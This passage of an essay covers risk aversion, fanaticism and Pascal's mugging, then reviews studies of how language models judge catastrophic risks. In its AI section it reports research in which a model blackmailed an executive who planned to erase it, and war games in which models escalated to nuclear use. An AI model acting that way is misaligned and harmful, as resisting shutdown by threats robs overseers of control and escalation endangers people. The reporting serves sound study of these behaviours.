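She applies this to people who will live with the effects of climate change. Suppose that unrestricted emissions carry a 5 percent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and otherwise bring a benefit of 500. Strict limits cut the chance to 1 percent but bring no benefit. Unrestricted emissions are better on average, at −25 compared with −100, but much worse with k = 2.5, at about −764 compared with −248. Since we can't ask future people whether they would accept the gamble, Buchak concludes that we should choose the limits.

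One objection is that people can also complain about too much caution. A passenger who misses a job interview because of the seat belts may think the driver should have asked. Buchak admits she does not know why we treat the two complaints differently, and says only that her principle fits our considered practices.

The principle also fails to support B, which is more likely than A to kill any given person. Even the most cautious people would prefer the smaller chance of the same death, so nobody could reject A as too risky for themselves. B is the better choice only if the government applies the extra weight to the national death toll. It would then expose every citizen to a greater risk of death to avoid a very bad total. People might agree to that, because they care about their country as well as their own lives, but an official's own aversion to large disasters does not justify doing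 it without asking them.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes this kind of caution from pessimism about unknown probabilities, and argues that caution is a better basis for the precautionary principle. If so, people who favor precaution have to defend their attitude to risk openly rather than rely on scientific uncertainty to justify it.

### What people still have to put into the formula

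To use these rules, people must first list the possible outcomes, judge how bad each one is, and decide how much extra weight to give the worst ones, and emotion can help with all three steps.

The list of possible outcomes matters most, because a calculation gives no weight to an outcome that nobody thought of. According to Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precaution. But somebody has to imagine the threat before anyone can check whether it is realistic. An uneasy resident may ask what happens if an accident also destroys the hospitals, and a calm engineer can then estimate how likely that is. The engineer could also have found the question by systematically checking everything the city depends on.

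Emotion may also help us decide how bad an outcome is, for example by making us notice that those at risk never agreed to it. It is less reliable for setting the extra weight, k. If people chose k by how strongly they recoiled from each danger, they would give a large weight to reactors and a small one to coal smoke, but a rule should treat like risks alike. It would be better to try a weight on several familiar dangers, see whether the results seem acceptable, and then use the same weight for a new one.

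Writing the numbers down separately also makes it easier to correct an error caused by fear. Suppose the inspector who dreads A and puts its yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 also counts simultaneous deaths as 1.5 times as bad as separate ones, and squares the probability to be cautious. Her figure for A is then about 3,000 deaths a year, 30 times the expected toll. Her fear may have raised the probability, the badness of the outcome and the weight, so that she counts the same worry three times. The extra badness and the extra weight may be defensible, but the probability is wrong, and a colleague who sees the three numbers side by side can correct it without asking her to care less about the accident.

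## Whether emotional resistance guards against fanaticism about tiny probabilities

Someone who always follows expected value may stake everything on a bet they will almost certainly lose. Most people recoil from such bets, and this reaction might give them a protection that someone without feelings would lack.

Philosophers call the willingness to take these bets fanaticism. It is the view that, however small the chance, a large enough possible good outweighs any given sure good, and a large enough possible harm outweighs any given sure harm. Expected value implies both claims if there is no limit to how good or bad things can get. Technology B kills 150 people a year for certain. By expected value, a one in a trillion yearly chance of catastrophe is worse than B if the catastrophe would kill or prevent the births of more than 150 trillion people. The total could be that high only if we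 count the future people who would never be born.

Giving something up for a small chance of preventing harm is not in itself fanatical. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, describes a woman who misses her mother's birthday because her cough, almost certainly an allergy, might be COVID-19 and she might infect her grandfather. Her sacrifice will probably achieve nothing, but it is sensible. The dispute is whether the same reasoning holds when the chance is a trillion times smaller and the stakes are larger to match.

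### Fifty thousand good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of giving ten years. He then keeps making such offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
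|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 10 × 0.999 = 9.99, so a person who maximizes expected years will accept every trade and almost certainly die that night. Refusing any single trade seems foolish, but ending up with the last ticket seems just as foolish.

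Beckstead and Thomas prove that this problem is not peculiar to expected value. Any theory that ranks uncertain prospects must have at least one of these features:

- It is reckless, which is their word for fanatical.
- It is timid, meaning that a slight drop in the probability of a good sometimes outweighs any increase in its size.
- It is non-transitive, meaning that it can rank X above Y and Y above Z without ranking X above Z.

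If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for some slight drop in its probability. If we repeat this trade often enough, the probability falls below any given threshold. Each prospect in the series is better than the one before it, so if the theory is transitive, the last is better than the first, and the theory is therefore reckless.

The same reasoning applies to Buchak's rule, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If the rule squares the probability of winning, a one in a million chance counts as one in a trillion, but a large enough prize still makes the gamble worth taking. The reasoning also applies to harms. Most people would think a 99.9 percent chance of 1,500 deaths worse than a certainty of 150, and a 99.8 percent chance of 15,000 worse still. Anyone who agrees at every such step has to conclude that some minute chance of a vast disaster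 is worse than technology B.

The usual way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose ten billion happy years come very close to the ceiling, and compare two bets on a coin toss. The first gives someone ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives them 10^80 happy years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. The ceiling makes the first bet better, because the extra second matters more than all the extra years. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe. They find a floor under badness even harder to believe, since each further year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad than the one before.

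They find recklessness just as troubling, because it requires preferring any chance of an infinite good to every finite good. They imagine that our descendants could build a utopia but instead spend nearly everything on looking for a way to create infinite value. No such way exists, but our descendants keep looking because they never become completely certain of that.

### A distant planet and the Indus Valley

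Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts fanaticism. His main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on mosquito nets, which will save one life, and spending it on research into an exotic kind of computer, which has a tiny chance of bringing about infinitely many blissful lives. He admits that his own intuition favors the nets, but he thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are even harder to accept.

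Suppose you think that saving a thousand lives for certain is better than a one in a trillion chance of saving any number of lives. If you also think that a one in a trillion chance of saving some large number of lives is better than saving one life for certain, then your ranking changes when we multiply every number of lives by a thousand, although nothing else about the choice has changed. If you think no number is large enough, then, strangely, there must be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as you like, such that no number of lives saved with the lower probability is better than a single life saved with the higher one.

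Wilkinson's other arguments concern things we cannot affect. Philosophers have long objected to the view that we should maximize average happiness, because whether to have a child would then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a similar objection. A simplified case, adapted from the introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*, shows why.

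You can add one happy life to the world for certain, or take a long shot with a 2 in a million chance of adding 999,999. Meanwhile, a distant planet has a 2 in a million chance of containing no happy lives, and a 1 in a million chance of containing each number from 1 to 999,998. By coincidence, your long shot succeeds exactly when the planet is empty. These are the chances for the total number of happy lives, yours and the planet's together:

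| Total | If you choose the sure life | If you take the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Each number from 2 to 999,998 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 999,999 | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |

The only difference is that the long shot moves a 1 in a million chance from the worst total to the best. Anyone who cares about the total should take it, given stochastic dominance, a principle almost everyone accepts. Under this principle, one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. So a person who would normally refuse the long shot has to accept it because of the inhabitants of a planet they will never visit.

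In Wilkinson's own version, the distant facts are about the past and have no connection with the bet. A sure benefit raises every possible total value a little, while a long shot gives every possible total a tiny chance of becoming enormous. If we are uncertain enough about how much good and bad the past contained, the long shot improves our chances of reaching any given total more than the sure benefit does, so it is better by stochastic dominance.

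Wilkinson then supposes that our uncertainty is about life in the Indus Valley civilization, which historians know relatively little about, and that years of digging would remove it. After the digging, someone who rejects fanaticism would go back to preferring the sure benefit, whatever the digging showed. They know this before they start, yet they must prefer the long shot until the work is done. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

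### The same objection from the other side

Russell shows that fanatics have the same trouble with learning. If fanaticism is true, we can design a lottery that is better than every prize it might give. In the best-known version, somebody flips a coin until it lands heads. The lottery saves two lives if that takes one flip, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ..., which is infinite, though every prize is finite.

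If two such lotteries each use their own coin, and every prize in the second is one life larger, the second is plainly better. But once we learn how many lives the second has saved, we would rather have an unused ticket for the first, because that number is finite. We know this in advance, so the fanatic changes their mind predictably too.

Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism relies on stochastic dominance and on the principle that we should not prefer an option if we know that further information would remove the preference. Russell proves that these two principles together rule out fanaticism. Since they also imply fanaticism when combined with Wilkinson's other premises, his premises cannot all be true.

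The argument from the distant planet is stronger. The principle that faraway uncertainty shouldn't affect our choices contradicts stochastic dominance if we apply it to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. But it is consistent if we restrict it to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and it still supports fanaticism. Russell worries that the only obvious reason to believe the restricted principle is the idea behind the general one, which is false or at least needs repair.

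One of his models gives *n* happy lives a value of −2^(−n), so each further happy life adds half as much value as the last and no prize can justify an extreme long shot. If we also insist that adding the same background lives to every option never changes how the options rank, we have to use the same formula for miserable lives, with *n* negative. Each further miserable life then adds twice as much loss as the last. Caution about goods thus leads to extreme fanaticism about harms, since a one in a million chance of 20 miserable lives comes out worse than one miserable life for certain.

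Russell says he does not know whether fanaticism is true, which seems the right attitude to these proofs. They show that every consistent position has some bizarre consequence, so having one is not enough to refute a position.

### Refusing every long shot

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) distinguishes rejecting fanaticism from accepting anti-fanaticism. Fanatics say that reason requires us to take a long shot if the prize is large enough. A person could deny this without accepting the anti-fanatic view that reason sometimes requires us to refuse, whatever the prize.

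He also points out that real long shots rarely start from certainty. A voter's candidate may already have a 50 percent chance of winning, which her vote raises very slightly. Likewise, people who work to prevent human extinction slightly change a probability that was never zero or one. To resist such long shots, an anti-fanatic has to hold that some sure benefit is better than any small enough shift in probability, no matter how much is at stake.

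Tarsney proves that this leads to circular preferences. Imagine a wheel with 1,000 equally likely slots, each worth 1,001 years of happy life. Someone offers to add a year to every slot in exchange for taking 1,001 years from one of them. An anti-fanatic who thinks a sure extra year is worth more than any 1 in 1,000 shift in probability will accept, and will accept again when the offer moves to the next slot. After 1,000 trades, every slot has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001. The anti-fanatic preferred every trade, but now has 1,000 years for certain instead of 1,001.

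The circle gets longer as the ignored probabilities get smaller. Someone who ignores only shifts below 1 in 10^15 would need at least 10^15 trades to complete it, so nobody will exploit them this way in practice. Tarsney still thinks the inconsistency is a serious problem. He recommends that people who dislike fanaticism leave some of these choices unranked, preferring neither the long shot nor the sure thing. This avoids the circle but gives little help to a judge who has to choose.

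### Pascal's mugging

Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal, and *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues it. A stranger in an alley has no weapon but says he has magical powers. He offers Pascal 10^18 days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10^16 chance that the man is honest, so the offer is worth 100 happy days on average. The wallet is worth only one, so he hands it over. If Pascal had been more suspicious, the mugger could have promised more.

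The philosopher Bradley Monton would tell Pascal to ignore probabilities that small, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. Monton's reason, as Wilkinson reports it, is that we live only once and for a short time. Expected value is a good policy for someone who can repeat a bet until the wins make up for the losses, and nobody can repeat Pascal's bet that often. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so their long shots will pay off eventually if they all maximize expected value. "Eventually" could be a long time. If 8 billion people each tried one of the devil's final tickets every second, they would wait more than 20,000 years on average for one to work. (Wilkinson thinks the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, which would help.)

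Monton's rule is hard to state without absurd results. Beckstead and Thomas observe that we can divide a 50 percent chance of ten happy years into many slightly different lives, each improbable enough for the rule to ignore. A better version ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes. But any cutoff treats probabilities just above and just below it very differently, and small risks add up. If a government ignores yearly risks below 1 in 50,000, and the country has 1,000 plants that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster per year, it ignores about a 1 percent chance of disaster every year. The rule also doesn't help with Tarsney's cases, where extinction and survival are both quite likely and only the change in their probabilities is tiny.

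Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, suggests ignoring outlandish possibilities instead of improbable ones. In his example, a warlord will release medicine for millions of children for pocket change, but only if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would pay, because snow is an ordinary event even when it is extremely unlikely. He would not pay a man who promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, because that could happen only if his best understanding of how the world works were wrong. Outlandishness captures the difference between these cases better than a probability cutoff does. Its weakness is that new dangers can look outlandish too, as a single bomb that could destroy a city would have in 1890.

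### Allowing for bad estimates

Another defense accepts expected value but questions Pascal's figures. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 1 in 10^16 from one of 1 in 10^20. In Russell's dialogue, a friend warns Pascal about such mistakes, and Pascal tries a simple model in which half of all muggers have the higher probability of being honest, half have the lower, and he can only guess which kind he has met. The average probability is then about 1 in 2 × 10^16. If Pascal guesses high and the mugger offers him what looks like a 50 percent profit, the offer is worth only three-quarters of his wallet, so he should refuse.

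But if Pascal guesses low, the mugger has to promise far more to produce the same apparent profit, and the offer is really worth over 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore turn down the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. A more realistic model, in which his errors vary continuously, has the same peculiarity. Under this model, he should divide an estimate of 1 in 10^12 by 225, and so refuse an apparent hundredfold return but accept a thousandfold one.

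Since the correction is always finite, a mugger can always overcome it by raising the stakes. Russell thinks it is more useful against honest enthusiasts. A charity that estimates its own chance of preventing a catastrophe cannot raise the stakes whenever a donor hesitates, and dividing its estimate by 225 may well be enough to decide whether to donate.

### Evidence or bias

None of these defenses depends on a feeling. The recoil might still be evidence that something is wrong with a bet, and it might prompt people to use the defenses. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that when the stakes are enormous and everything depends on a tiny probability, we naturally start to wonder whether our evidence is reliable and whether someone is tricking us.

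Suppose an adviser calculates that if a health minister spends her whole vaccine budget on an untested device, there is a one in a trillion chance of saving 10^18 future people, or a million lives on average. She recoils and asks where the figure of one in a trillion came from. The adviser guessed it, and one in a quintillion (10^18) would have been just as reasonable, which would lower the average to one life. In this case, her recoil kept her from spending the whole budget because of a bad model.

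Emotional resistance has guarded against fanaticism by prompting people to question the model, which a written rule could also do. The rule might require an independent check whenever most of the expected value comes from a probability that nobody can measure. If the check confirms the figure, the resistance gives no further reason to refuse. It can hardly be a response to the size of the prize, since nobody feels the difference between 10^18 and 10^80 lives.

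Wilkinson argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are too unreliable to count for much against fanaticism. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another study, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. He also cites the insurance experiment in which some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of loss, but he leaves out that others bid far too much.

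These studies show that people handle small probabilities badly. But no participants were offered a bet like Pascal's, and a 1 percent risk is far larger than the probability in such a bet. Kaczmarek thinks many people share his reactions to the magician and the warlord, though a few he spoke to thought it reasonable to refuse both. This is only an impression, and it doesn't tell us whether the refusals come from fear, disbelief or a dislike of being cheated.

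The errors Wilkinson describes matter most for ordinary dangers. If 8 billion people each face a one in a million risk of death, about 8,000 of them will die. Someone who dismisses that risk as readily as the mugger's threat is making a serious mistake, and an especially harmful one if they regulate medicines or reactors. They can't tell a risk of one in a million from one of 10^-16 by how little each worries them, so they need to calculate.

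Emotional recoil also protects people less well from threats than from promises. Suppose the mugger threatens Pascal with many days of misery unless he hands over his wallet, and Pascal gives the threat a 1 in 10^16 chance of being carried out. If a day of misery is as bad as losing the wallet, paying maximizes expected value only when the threat exceeds 10^16 days. But suppose fear leads Pascal to weigh probabilities as the students in Basel did when they chose between unpleasant side effects. Their curve, extrapolated absurdly far beyond the data, turns 1 in 10^16 into about 1 in 50,000, so a threat of about 50,000 days would be enough to make him pay.

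## How language models judge catastrophic risks

Roeser (2021) doubts that machines can replace people in moral decisions about risk. In *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that people presumably outperform artificial intelligence in ethical sensitivity and imagination, because these abilities depend on having a body and a place in the world. She concludes that people should think critically about which tasks to delegate to machines and let their emotions inform the decision.

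Danielsen and Roeser (2025) also argue, in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*, that an AI system cannot have human values or emotions because it lacks human needs. People need relationships, for example, so they value trust and react emotionally to signs that someone is or isn't trustworthy. An AI system may need data, but only as a car needs fuel, to serve somebody else's purposes. They conclude that AI should at most support decisions that affect human values.

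Danielsen and Roeser use a Dutch scandal as their example. The tax authorities used an automated system that gave extra scrutiny to families with dual citizenship and non-Western backgrounds, and demanded enormous repayments after tiny mistakes. Many families were ruined. Danielsen and Roeser think a compassionate perspective could have alerted people to the injustice. They may be right, but people had built the racist assumptions into the system, and officials who were capable of compassion did nothing for years. A calm auditor who compared the size of the mistakes with the size of the demands could also have found the problem.

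The argument about needs explains where human values come from, but it doesn't show that a judge who learned those values from other people would apply them badly. Language models are a good way to investigate this. Companies make them by training a program to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and then to answer questions. Researchers still dispute whether such a model can have anything like dread.

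### Patterns of emotion inside a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a vector, or list of numbers, for each emotion, such as fear or calm. They could then measure how strongly each vector was present in the model's activity, or add it to that activity, which is called steering, to see what changed.

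When only the dose changed in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain, the strength of the patterns changed with it. Researchers could use the same method to test whether the pattern for fear keeps getting stronger as a death toll rises from a thousand to a million.

Steering also changed what the model did. In one test, it read company emails showing that an executive was about to erase it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs without steering, in 72 percent when the researchers steered it toward desperation, and in none when they steered it toward calm. Steering it away from nervousness also made blackmail more common, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. Although both emotions are close to fear, desperation seems to have encouraged misconduct while nervousness restrained it.

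Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and do not claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even that name goes too far, because fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, whereas Claude's patterns only influence what it writes. They suspect the model has learned the concept of fear. They would accept that a machine without a body or conscious feelings had emotions if these patterns reorganized how it processed information in a lasting way. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) asks for evidence of states that depend on the system's own history, since a model could learn from human writing how fear is related to anger or shame without having any of them.

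### Simulated nuclear crises

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models played the leaders of eight countries over 14 simulated days. They chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. Their choices matched on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the models' choices were generally more aggressive, though how aggressive depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it simulate a discussion among the players first.

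In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases a simulated accident had escalated a less extreme choice.

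One of Payne's explanations is that models lack the fear that influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Another is that they learned from Cold War strategists who regarded tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He also points out that people have had nuclear weapons for only 80 years, so their restraint may be more fragile than it looks.

A lack of fear cannot fully explain why language models used nuclear weapons in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. If it never felt fear, something else must have restrained it when there was no deadline. The games also had no human players, so we don't know whether people would have used fewer weapons in a game where nobody could die.

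Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a simpler decision. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a country with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the other side could not retaliate. The instructions said that the nuclear-armed country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or morality.

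In one version, the country was going to win anyway, so there was almost nothing to gain from launching. Five of the models still launched in 79 to 100 percent of runs in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in. When the instructions were in English, it launched in 93 percent of runs if it reasoned in English and in 37 percent if it reasoned in Japanese. (Merely telling it to reason in English had raised the rate from 40 percent.)

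This difference between languages comes from what the model learned from text, unless a model can feel dread in one language and not in another. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with their victims. This is plausible but can't explain everything, because Sonnet never launched in French either. Gemini Pro 3.1, by contrast, launched in 100 percent of runs in French and 53 percent in English.

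The third measure of judgment is noticing moral features other than size, and Sonnet often did this by mentioning civilians or morality without being prompted. In English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it mentioned them and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Five other models usually launched. We can't tell whether moral considerations changed Sonnet's decision, because it wrote its reasoning and decision together.

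### Adding fear to a judge

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested how Qwen3, a small model, chose between a sure sum of money and a chance of a larger one. When the model reasoned before answering, it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value, and it weighted outcomes almost exactly by their stated probabilities. The students in Basel who chose between side effects were much less sensitive to probability, though they faced unpleasant outcomes rather than prizes.

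The model also showed caution by usually choosing an even chance of winning over an unknown one. This suggests that a judge may avoid unknown odds without being afraid of them, which matters for new technologies because nobody can estimate their dangers well.

Tak and colleagues then tried to make the model fearful. When they told it to act as if it were mildly afraid, it never gambled, however good the odds. In an example from their paper, a model concludes that it should gamble but declines because the user wants it to show fear. The model is acting out fear, and doing so inaccurately, since frightened people still take some gambles. Steering the model with a fear vector also made it more cautious, but its choices still depended on how good the gamble was. Both methods made its choices somewhat less consistent.

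Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, tested fear on a task closer to that of the inspectors of technology A. A model judged from photographs taken after earthquakes which of 65 buildings were unsafe. It flagged only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 safe ones. Zhou then found a fear vector using emotional photographs that showed no damaged buildings, and added it to the model's activity. With the vector added, the model flagged 28 of the unsafe buildings, but Zhou's figures imply that it also wrongly flagged 10 of the safe ones.

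There are two ways a judge could come to flag more unsafe buildings. It could get better at recognizing them, or it could demand less evidence before raising an alarm. Signal detection theory measures these separately:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of unsafe buildings that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other buildings it flags. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling the two kinds of building apart, and a higher c means it needs stronger evidence to flag a building.

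Adding a fear vector lowered the decision criterion (c) from 1.35 to −0.16, so the model classified buildings as unsafe on much less evidence. But sensitivity (d′) also fell, from 1.52 to 1.03, so the model was no better at distinguishing unsafe buildings from safe ones. Adding a happiness vector or a random one had no significant effect.

After an earthquake, finding 18 more unsafe buildings is probably worth 10 false alarms. But the fear helped only because the model had flagged too few buildings. If it had flagged too many, more fear would have made it worse. An engineer might get the same improvement by lowering the threshold for raising an alarm. The test used one small model and a small set of buildings, but it is the clearest evidence so far that something like fear can make a machine more cautious without making it better at recognizing danger.

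*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) gave an even smaller model an imitation of Damasio's bodily signals while it played a simplified version of his card game. A weak signal changed how the model described things, but changing its choices took a signal four times as strong. If this holds for larger models, a model could sound worried about a danger and still not act on it.

### Verdicts borrowed from people who feel dread

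These judgments are hard to interpret mainly because models learn from people who feel dread. If a model rejects technology A, it may have weighed the accident against B's pollution, or it may be repeating what frightened people have written about similar technologies. It may also have learned their mistakes about how likely accidents are. So a cautious model is weak evidence that judges don't need dread, because the caution may come from other people's dread. A reckless model is also weak evidence that judges do need dread, because it may have learned from military strategists or followed an instruction to win.

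Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over our future. He compared their answers with those that AI researchers had given to the same question:

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
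| Middle 90 percent of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models' estimates vary far less than the researchers' do, but this doesn't make them more reliable. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the models probably give something like an average of what people have written. If so, asking 241 models is not much better than asking one. More expensive models gave higher estimates, which could mean that more capable models estimate the danger more accurately, but we can't check this because nobody knows the true probability.

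Ratings of more ordinary risks raise the same problem. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks 1.66 points lower on average than human experts did. The models may have underestimated the risks, or the experts may have been too worried, and we can't tell which from the difference alone.

Models also make mistakes that people don't. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and 285 Americans responded to the same 22 dilemmas. The models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did. In a second study, with 490 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" regardless of how the question was phrased. A model with this bias might answer "no" both to "Should the government ban this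 technology?" and to "Should the government allow this technology?" PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models also showed both biases in more natural dilemmas, while people showed neither. These models are now old, but the result is a reason not to infer a model's attitude to risk from one wording of a question.

Games and questionnaires also have no real victims. Part of GPT-5.2's justification for one of its launches in Touchent's game was that the game had no penalty for launching, which was true. A person playing a board game might reason the same way and still be horrified by a real order to launch.

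### What a fair test would need

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models with 100 people on the same three tasks, using the same interface. A test of judgment about catastrophes could use this method with invented technologies, so that neither people nor models could repeat a familiar opinion. Researchers should also reverse the wording of each question and ask it in several languages. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give the same estimates when developers leave published estimates out of the models' training data.

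Each measure needs its own task and its own standard of correctness. These are some possibilities:

| Measure | Task | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Getting probabilities right | Estimate the yearly chance of an accident from a simulated plant's record of small failures | Is close to the chance built into the simulation |
| Responding to the size of a harm | Decide how much to spend on preventing accidents that kill between 1,000 and 1 million people | Rises with the death toll, as the judge's stated value for each life requires |
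| Noticing other moral features | Review a long safety file in which one line reveals that nobody consulted the residents | Raises the problem without prompting, and doesn't object to harmless novelty |
| Being moved to act | Decide whether to use up a limited budget to report a fault | Reports serious faults and ignores trivial ones |

The third measure has the most disputable standard. A panel, presumably made up of people who feel dread, would have to decide in advance which moral features matter. A model could then score well by sharing the panel's blind spots.

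The test must also include rare disasters, but a judge who makes a few hundred choices will probably never see one. Researchers could have each judge write a policy, such as a rule for when to shut down a reactor, and simulate a million years under it. A disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would happen about 100 times if the policy did nothing to prevent it. Researchers could then count the deaths under each policy, along with the costs of needless shutdowns.

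Researchers could test what dread contributes by comparing people who feel more and less of it. They could also test the same model with a fear vector added, with it subtracted and with no change, using other vectors as a check, as Zhou did. This would be a cleaner comparison than studying patients with brain damage, but it would still show only the effect of a pattern that resembles fear. Steering can also make a model less consistent in other ways.

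Real stakes are the hardest part to match between people and models. Researchers can pay people according to their choices, but as far as anyone knows, money doesn't motivate a model. Researchers could instead let every judge's choices determine how much a charity receives, so that a decision would at least have the same consequences for other people whether a person or a model made it.
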